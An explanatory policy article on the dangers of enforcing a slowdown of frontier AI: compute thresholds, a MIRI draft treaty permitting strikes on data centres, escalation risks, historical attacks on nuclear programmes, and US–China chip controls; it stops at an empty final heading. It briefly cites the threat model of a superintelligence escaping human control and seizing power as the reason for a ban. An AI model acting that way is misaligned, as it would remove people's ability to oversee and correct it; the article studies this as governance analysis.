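# Catastrophic Hazards Created by Enforcing a Slowdown of AI Development

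## What would enforcing an AI slowdown involve, and which dangers come from the enforcement itself?

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, which is work on the most capable general-purpose systems. It can range from a licensing rule to a full halt. A halt, or pause, stops a defined activity, such as very large training runs, for a limited or open-ended time. Most supporters worry that superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone.

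A developer that stops alone mostly lets its competitors catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced on other countries might gain a couple of years. Proposals for a long halt therefore include ways to restrain companies and states that don't want to stop, and these measures can themselves do harm. For example, two governments might go to war over a suspected violation, or a surveillance system might stay in use after it is no longer needed.

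### Compute, algorithms and FLOP thresholds

A modern AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them. In training, computers run the model on enormous amounts of data while an automatic procedure nudges the numbers to improve its outputs. The model's capability depends heavily on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. It also depends on algorithms, the methods of training, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute.

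Governments would find it very hard to police algorithms directly, since people can share them by email. Chips are easier to track because they are physical, expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Their supply chain is also narrow. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the proposed agreement, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. (Scher and colleagues work at the institute, known as MIRI, which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.) Inspectors can count new chips at the factory. Chips already sold are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues would have intelligence and police agencies look for them through supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers.

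A FLOP threshold is a legal limit on the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in a training run. A small cluster that runs for years can therefore reach the same total as a large one that runs for weeks. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its rated speed for ordinary training. At half that rate, a thousand H100s reach 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks, while sixteen need about four years. Very small clusters take so long that a regulator can ignore them, at least at first.

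Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. To keep the limit effective, regulators must either keep lowering the threshold, which brings more and more ordinary computers under supervision, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

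### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty that shows roughly what a strict slowdown would involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries join over time. The two countries would govern it through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

Members prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to MIRI about thirty models had passed 10^25 by 2025. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train new ones above the limit.

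Owners of any cluster larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) must move it into a monitored facility. The coalition tracks new chips as factories produce them. It also restricts research that would advance general capabilities towards superintelligence or make it harder for the parties to verify each other's compliance, such as research on spreading one training run across many scattered sites. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stay legal. The restrictions last until the parties judge that AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades, though a member can withdraw on twelve months' notice.

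Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American technological lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections and creating "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They accept these drawbacks because they think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable and that racing ahead is more dangerous. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

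### The ladder of enforcement

The available measures form a rough ladder, from rules that a government applies to its own companies up to force against another state.

Domestic licensing is the least confrontational way to enforce a slowdown. A developer must get permission before it trains or releases a model, and courts punish those who proceed without it. Because the developer is subject to the enforcing government's laws, the government doesn't have to threaten another country. Export controls are more confrontational. A government bars the sale of chips, chip-making equipment or model access to foreign buyers. It doesn't need consent from the buyers' country, which may well see the controls as hostile. In the MIRI draft, coalition members use export controls mainly against states that stay outside the agreement.

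Inspections depend on consent. Under the draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve, on site, any training run above 10^22 FLOP. A member could also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a facility it finds suspicious. A member that receives an inquiry about its conduct would have five days to respond. If the Executive Council confirms a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for economic and diplomatic sanctions such as trade and asset restrictions or visa bans.

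Sabotage means damaging a project without an open attack, for instance by corrupting a training run with a cyberattack. The most severe measure is military force, which the draft permits against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods fail.

Each enforcement measure has a weakness that tempts governments to adopt a stronger one. A licensing law doesn't restrain rivals abroad. Export controls come too late for a country that already has enough chips, and inspectors can examine only the sites they know about and can enter. A government convinced that a hidden project could kill everyone will want to go further than sanctions.

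### Where slowdown proposals stand in December 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most sweeping American bill in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and reviews in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and US foreign policy would aim to extend the ban worldwide through agreements and export controls. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Britain's plan is milder. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". The four guardrails that the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw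 a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use, and none of them limits training. The Trump administration has resisted calls for more oversight, but it has already used export controls. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals from two models made by the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood the government to be worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards rather than the pace of AI, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. By 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was back, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.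 An executive order that President Trump issued in June disclaims any mandatory licensing, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, nonetheless sees an emerging licensing system that is voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models.

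### Which dangers come from enforcement

Three kinds of risk matter when deciding whether to slow AI development. Launch risk is the one-off chance that deploying superintelligence ends in catastrophe, for example because the system pursues goals its makers never intended and seizes control. Background hazard is the yearly chance of catastrophe from sources other than advanced AI, such as a nuclear war over a border dispute, and it exists whether or not AI is slowed. Enforcement hazard is the chance of catastrophe caused by imposing, policing or ending a slowdown. For example, one great power might bomb another's data centre because it believes the site hides a banned training run, and the fighting might turn nuclear. That war would count as an enforcement hazard because the attack would not have happened without the ban.

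Philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once (launch risk), but a small daily danger adds up for as long as the patient waits. The analogy leaves out enforcement hazard, which could be added as an infection the patient catches in hospital while waiting for a better surgeon.

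Bostrom argues, from the interests of people alive today, that long delays are seldom worth their cost. The same paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Six of them arise from imposing, policing or ending the pause:

- Development carries on elsewhere, underground or in the hands of less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work from civilian to military projects, with weaker democratic oversight and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups.
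- Parties to an international agreement cheat through covert programmes, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
- The control apparatus that enforces the pause pushes society in a totalitarian direction.
- Hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still. This builds up an overhang, unused potential that developers can exploit quickly once the pause ends, so that AI advances explosively.
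- A moratorium that began as a brief measure hardens into a permanent ban.

The other eight come from delay or from the politics around it. A pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help. Badly designed rules might produce box-ticking in place of safety work. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the people who gave them lose credibility. Bostrom also mentions recession and a more zero-sum politics, longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced, radicalisation among campaigners, and a backlash in which AI companies unite against safety researchers. Finally, a push for a pause may alert governments to AI's strategic value and intensify their competition. This last one is hard to classify, because export controls on chips could also alert them, which would make it an enforcement hazard. Bostrom treats the loss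 of AI's benefits as a separate and large harm, since 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure.

These eight matter a great deal to whether a slowdown is a good idea overall, but they would exist however well it was enforced. Bostrom lists fourteen things that could go wrong but doesn't assign a probability to any of them.

Neither stricter nor looser enforcement would reduce all six enforcement hazards at once. Bostrom observes that a tightly enforced global ban is more likely to become permanent, because AI development could not continue anywhere, and that the enforcement regime might grow into a global totalitarian system. Under a loosely enforced ban, development would continue in covert programmes and in the states least willing to cooperate. A voluntary pause, in which a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions until a competitor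 catches up, avoids most of these problems. But Bostrom thinks any current lead is only a few months.

How bad these hazards are depends partly on whether humanity could recover. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe, but the survivors might rebuild. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential, as when a superintelligence kills everyone. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive wars, engineered pandemics and police-state oppression, but plausibly would not survive losing control to AI. For anyone who agrees, a slowdown can be worth a substantial risk of war. The argument is weaker against two items on Bostrom's list, a world government that nobody can ever remove and a ban that nobody ever lifts, because either could permanently deprive humanity of most of its potential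 without killing anyone.

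## Could enforcing a ban on advanced AI start a war?

Some supporters of a ban on superintelligence think governments should be ready to enforce it by bombing. In the best-known version, a TIME essay titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) proposed shutting down every large cluster of AI chips, including military ones, and capping the compute anyone may use for training. He wrote that if a country that had not joined the ban built a cluster anyway, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that reduced the risk of large training runs.

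Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and that expectation can justify even a strike that risks nuclear war. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that bombing a data centre has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, which is an expected 100 million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the strike would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1.25 percentage points. A smaller reduction would be enough if future generations also count. But the strike might not lower the chance enough, because the project may have been less dangerous than the attacker thought, or the target may rebuild it in a bunker a year later.

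Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wants people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. But a nuclear war over a data centre is also hypothetical, so the dispute is about how likely each catastrophe is.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, gives force a smaller role. It argues that leaders who understood the danger would want to join a ban, since they would die along with everyone else. It reserves force for a leader who disagrees and presses ahead, and argues that governments should announce in advance that they would use it, so that nobody miscalculates. If the target then chose to escalate, the page argues, saving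 humanity would justify even a war.

### What Article XII of the MIRI draft permits

The MIRI draft puts this into treaty language. Under Article XII, a member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The options include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues attach several conditions:

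- The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The member must limit harm to civilians where practical. It may not use the action to seize territory or resources, change a regime or pursue wider military aims.
- At the start, or as soon as security allows, it must publish a statement that explains the purpose, names the targets and sets out when it will stop.
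- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, once the target verifiably gives up or destroys the hardware, or once the member itself decides that the threat has passed.
- Other members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression and not to retaliate.
- The Executive Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that a member broke these rules, it can call for sanctions.

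These conditions would rule out some abuses, but the attacker decides for itself whether the evidence is credible and needs nobody's approval before it acts. The exception for emergencies could also cover most real cases, because a country that thinks a rival is close to superintelligence will feel it has no time for sanctions. The later review is weakest against the countries most able to bomb. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself unless the final text took away its vote.

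Article XII also applies to countries that never joined and to those that have left. A departing member must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment during its twelve months' notice, and it can still be attacked if it later pursues superintelligence. Yet only members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as a legal basis, and argue that AI moves fast enough to require "pre-emptive" action. But Article 51 refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike an enemy that is about to attack, and a half-finished training run is even further from an armed attack. Bombing the data centre would be a preventive strike, meaning an attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability.

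### Why a state might attack before it is overtaken

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers explanations for why states fight anyway. One of them, which applies to preventive war, is the commitment problem: a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to restrain itself later.

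Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100 points to each. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, so A can expect 60 points from a war. But B is about to become so strong that A's chance will fall to 20%. B could then expect 70 points from a war (80 minus the 10 lost by fighting), so it would never concede more than 30. B can promise today to keep giving A 60 points, but nobody can make B keep that promise once it is strong. A therefore does better to attack now, unless it can gain enough in the meantime to make up for its later losses.

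If A's chance fell only to 60%, B would later be willing to concede up to 70 points to avoid a war, which leaves room for a deal. In this example, war becomes attractive once A expects its chance to fall by more than 20 percentage points, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the same logic lies behind several apparently different causes of war. The danger comes from a shift in power that is large and fast relative to the losses from fighting.

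Superintelligence could produce an extreme shift in power. A government that expects a rival's AI to disarm it would see almost no chance of winning a later war. Nuclear weapons discourage preventive attacks, because a war that might destroy both countries can be worse than losing whatever they are fighting over. The theory therefore predicts preventive attacks mainly on countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. A government that shares Yudkowsky's view has less reason for restraint, since it expects its people to die if the rival's project succeeds and can't accept any settlement that lets the project continue.

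A treaty could ease the commitment problem, because inspectors can check promises that governments would otherwise have to take on trust. It could also create new reasons to fight. A training run that rivals might have tolerated becomes a violation, and under the treaty, force is a legitimate response. Only the additional wars that result count as an enforcement hazard.

An agreement could also fail without a war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, warns that members who have their own chips and doubt that they can stop a rogue project may abandon the agreement and join the race.

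### How a strike could lead to nuclear war

Suppose that American intelligence agencies believe a nuclear-armed country is training a banned model near its capital. The United States asks for an inspection, but the country's government refuses, perhaps because the site also holds military computers. An American cyberattack delays the training run but doesn't end it, so the United States destroys the buildings with cruise missiles, killing several hundred people. The government would look weak if it did nothing, so it fires at the base that launched the missiles. The United States then attacks the country's radars, command posts and missile launchers to protect its own forces.

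At that point the war could turn nuclear even if nobody wants it to. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) points out that nuclear and conventional forces often share warning and command systems. If an attack destroys a country's early-warning radars, that country can't tell whether the attacker is protecting its own aircraft or preparing to destroy the country's nuclear arsenal. The country may move its nuclear missiles out of their bases to protect them, which looks to the attacker like preparation for a launch. Either government might then use a small nuclear weapon to shock the other into stopping, and the other might reply in kind.

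The crisis could also end at any of these steps. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, exchanged air strikes in 2019 and again in May 2025, and each time they stopped within days. How far a strike on a data centre escalated would depend heavily on whose it was.

A country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector can't escalate to nuclear war, so the likely danger is a conventional war, which can still be very large. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. But Iran is a strong regional power, and many possible violators could do much less.

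If a nuclear-armed country such as Russia refused to join the agreement, attacking one of its data centres could lead directly to a nuclear crisis. Russia's published doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty. Russia would decide whether the destruction of one data centre met that description. The coalition could instead deny such a country chips, which would be much safer but would become less effective as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous training.

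The worst case is a violation by a nuclear-armed member, above all the United States or China. The MIRI team expects the coalition to include the countries that hold most of the world's AI hardware, so its leading members would also be the best placed to break the ban. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and Article XII would add a promise not to retaliate. But if a government is willing to break the treaty's central rule, there is little reason to trust its promises about how it would respond to being bombed.

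The draft's inspection rules add to this problem. A challenge inspection needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look like guilt, and the other power would then have to rely on its own spies, live with the uncertainty, or use pressure that might end in force.

### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

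Governments have attacked nuclear programmes many times, though none has bombed a country to stop it from building superintelligence. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps looked for every case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Their statistical analysis found that this was more likely when the two countries had already fought violently, when the country building the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. If AI enforcement followed the same pattern, a government that discovered a hidden AI cluster would be more likely to attack if it belonged to an enemy, and more likely to give a private warning if it belonged to an ally.

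Great powers have considered attacking each other's nuclear programmes and held back. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) describes how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes. In September 1964, Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first weapon a month later. The advisers did not think a Chinese bomb would mean the end of the United States, but MIRI believes roughly that about superintelligence.

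Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 made a nuclear weapon technically harder for Iraq to build but strengthened Iraq's determination to build one. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which drew on new Iraqi sources, found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started one in secret. It was badly run and had to take a slower technical route, yet within ten years Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon. The raid is often described as a success because the reactor was destroyed and Iraq never got a bomb, but it was the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed that ended the programme.

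Sabotage has provoked milder responses. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that it may have broken about a thousand of them. Iran did not go to war over it. But the attack seems to have delayed Iran's enrichment program only slightly. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period, and that Iran learned from the attack how to protect its plants better.

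In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing began and did not return for almost four years. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so there was none for the bombing to delay. The bombing did deprive outsiders of their best source of information about Iraq's weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded on mistaken evidence.

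The June 2025 attack on Iran matters most to this debate because supporters of a ban have cited it. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the American part, which it calls a limited strike, as a precedent for this kind of enforcement. Israel started bombing on 13 June, and the United States joined nine days later. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. This seriously reduced Iran's ability to enrich more uranium.

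The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that before the bombing Iran had made 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% used in weapons. Its director general has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that inspectors, who should check such material every month, have been unable to verify it since the bombing.

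The bombing also stopped a planned inspection. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The attack ended the access that could have let outsiders find out what was there. This differs from Iraq, where bombing drove the programme into hiding, because Iran had declared the plant before the attack.

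In November 2026 Iran told the agency that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential, the Associated Press reported. An AI agreement would also depend on inspectors and whistleblowers, and a government that fears being bombed has good reason to see both as sources of targeting information.

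The first round of fighting ended after twelve days, and the conflict looked contained for some months. But on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A deal signed in June set a 60-day deadline for ending the war and reaching a nuclear accord (WTOP News, *The 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal is expiring*, 2026), but the ceasefire collapsed in July. By November the two governments were negotiating, and President Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

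The first war does not fully explain the second. American and Israeli leaders also cited Iran's missiles, its killing of protesters and its support for armed groups abroad. Still, the strikes of 2025 did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, and within nine months the same countries were fighting a much bigger war. One of its stated aims was regime change, which Article XII forbids. Once a war had begun, countries might soon stop observing the written limits on a Protective Action.

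### How data centres differ from enrichment plants

A large data centre is easier to destroy than a uranium enrichment plant. Iran built its Fordow plant inside a mountain, while most data centres are big, thin-walled buildings with obvious power lines and cooling equipment. Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in September, months after Iran attacked them during the Iran war, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

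Data centres are just as easy to attack in retaliation. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they hit an Amazon site in Bahrain in July because the United States had struck the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026). A coalition that bombed a banned training run would have to expect attacks on its own legal data centres.

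Destroyed AI chips might take longer to replace than destroyed nuclear equipment. Iran can make its own centrifuges, but a coalition that controlled the narrow chip supply chain could refuse to supply new chips. The MIRI team adds that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country cut off from new ones would fall further behind each year. A strike on a country already cut off could therefore gain more time than the raid on Osirak did.

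Software is much harder to destroy by bombing. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in two bytes, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. If the developers have copied a trained model elsewhere, destroying the data centre won't deprive them of the model or what they learned by making it. They would still need chips to run it at scale, but far fewer than they needed to train it. An attack is therefore most useful early in a training run, but that is also when there is the least evidence of what the run is for.

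Bombing an AI data centre would also harm civilians differently from bombing a nuclear facility. It could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices whose services may run in the same building, though it doesn't risk releasing radioactive material. The same chips can also run permitted models one day and train a banned one the next.

### Would a clear threat make force unnecessary?

Supporters of Article XII hope that nobody would ever have to use it. Treaties often leave the possibility of force unstated, but Scher and colleagues state it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, which they think works better when everyone knows the consequences. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even a leader who thought the great powers were wrong would probably not test them if they all said they would treat a superintelligence project as a threat to their lives. Fearon's theory gives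 this some support. Another of his explanations for war is that states misjudge one another's resolve, partly because each has reasons to bluff, and a clear and believable warning makes that mistake less likely.

North Korea is an example of how such a threat can fail. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul in response, and the two governments negotiated a freeze. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop North Korea. The United States was far stronger throughout, but an attack would have brought too much harm to South Korea, its ally, and North Korea had reason to think so.

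If Anyone Builds It presents North Korea as somewhat reassuring, because its leaders have never used their nuclear weapons and evidently don't want to die. For an AI ban, though, it is more worrying that they built the weapons at all. A country can own a nuclear bomb for decades without using it, but in MIRI's view, building a superintelligence would itself be fatal. A leader who agreed would not need to be deterred, but one who expected superintelligence to bring safety and power, as North Korea's leaders expected of the bomb, might take the same gamble.

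The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against a similar treaty for AI mainly by pointing to the record of the nuclear one. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since that treaty was ratified, and the article credits American power and security guarantees, more than the treaty, with stopping others. Four in more than half a century is arguably a good result for nuclear weapons, but it would not be good enough for superintelligence if MIRI is right that one reckless project could undo everyone else's caution.

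A threat also has to come with a believable promise to leave a country alone if it complies. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq and after long talks about lifting sanctions. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea said that disarming had left Libya open to attack. Article XII's ban on regime change is meant to provide such a promise. A government's trust in it would depend less on the wording than on how the strongest members had treated countries that disarmed before.

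## Could chip controls or sabotage cause a crisis between great powers without any treaty?

A great power can slow a rival's AI without a treaty by refusing to sell it chips or by sabotaging its projects. The United States has kept its best AI chips from China since October 2022, and some strategists expect governments to start sabotaging each other's data centres as AI becomes more powerful. American officials have justified the chip controls mainly by citing the Chinese military's use of AI, and the Trump administration wants American AI to advance quickly. But a coalition that banned superintelligence would use the same controls against countries that stayed outside, so China's response is useful evidence of how a powerful country might react.

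### How the chip controls work

No country makes advanced AI chips on its own. Besides Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the industry relies on SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States for the fast memory beside each processor. American and Japanese companies make the machines that coat and etch the silicon. Every advanced chip factory uses American technology, and the United States claims authority over chips made with that technology, even abroad. It can therefore forbid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making AI chips for Chinese customers.

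In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of chips above certain performance limits and of equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for the Chinese market, but the United States restricted those too in 2023. China's main alternative is Huawei's AI chips, which the Chinese company SMIC makes on older machines. They have been slower than Nvidia's, and SMIC has struggled to make enough of them.

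The Trump administration has loosened some controls. In May 2025 it scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, two days before the rule was due to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the earlier limits, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

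### China's countermeasures

China has responded mostly by restricting minerals that other countries need for electronics, cars and weapons.

| Date | American or allied measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The US bars sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | China complains to the World Trade Organization |
| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict chipmaking machines; the US tightens its chip limits | China bars Micron from critical infrastructure and requires export licences for gallium, germanium and graphite |
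| December 2024 | The US restricts fast memory and blacklists about 140 more companies | A day later, China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| September–October 2025 | The US extends its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by those already on it | China requires licences even for foreign goods that contain traces of its rare earths |
| November 2025 | The US suspends the ownership rule for a year | China suspends the new licences, and its ban on selling the three metals, for about a year |

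China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, which is used in radars and fast electronics. But the US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy only about $3.4 billion. Rare earths gave China more leverage, because car makers and arms manufacturers need them for magnets. In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and Ford ran so short of magnets that it closed a Chicago plant for a week. The tariff dispute then merged with the dispute over chips. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, and lifted the restriction in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences.

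These disputes also hurt other countries. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks Honda had to stop production in Mexico. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. In all these disputes, governments did economic damage and then bargained.

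Chips also get past the controls. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senators asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said that during inspections of its data centres, Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them, and argued that no company could stop smuggling alone.

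The smuggling may lead to stricter enforcement. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, the door "must be slammed shut". Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that helps locate its chips. Such tracking can alarm Chinese officials even if it reassures American ones. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. The government later discouraged companies from buying it.

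### Would chip controls make a war over Taiwan more likely?

TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has threatened to take by force. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and keeps less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so the Chinese navy could shut down the factories with a blockade, without attacking them directly.

When China could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that shut the factories would have hurt both China and the United States. Chip controls reduce what China would lose in such a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China expected to lose 100 points in a war over Taiwan, 15 of them from losing Taiwanese AI chips. Once the United States has cut off those chips, China would lose only 85 points from a war, while America's losses would stay the same. If China also feared that American AI would soon give the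 United States a decisive military advantage, it would have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described.

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the usual example of how cutting off a great power's supplies can lead to war. In the summer of 1941, the United States froze Japanese assets and stopped selling Japan oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America and had perhaps two years' supply left. Its leaders chose to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and attacked the American fleet to protect that campaign.

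China can't seize chip production the way Japan seized oilfields. Engineers can repair a captured oilfield and restart production, but TSMC's factories need Dutch technicians, Japanese chemicals, American software and thousands of Taiwanese engineers. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Broken Nest* (2021) that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. China also makes some of its own AI chips, whereas Japan had very little oil. Any war between China and the United States could now become nuclear.

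Chip controls give China more reason to shut down Taiwan's chip factories than to capture them. A blockade would stop production and hurt America's AI companies more than China's. But it would also deprive China of the ordinary Taiwanese chips that its electronics industry still buys, and would probably bring sanctions on much of its other trade. Selling China second-best chips would preserve part of its interest in keeping the factories open, though it would also speed up Chinese AI. TSMC's new factories in Arizona reduce what America would lose in a blockade, and so reduce China's reason to impose one, but they might also weaken America's reason to defend Taiwan.

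China's claim to Taiwan is much older than AI, and its leaders would weigh chips alongside nationalism, military risk and the stability of their own rule when deciding whether to attack. Chip controls might lead them to attack if they were already close to doing so, but the controls are unlikely to cause a war by themselves.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

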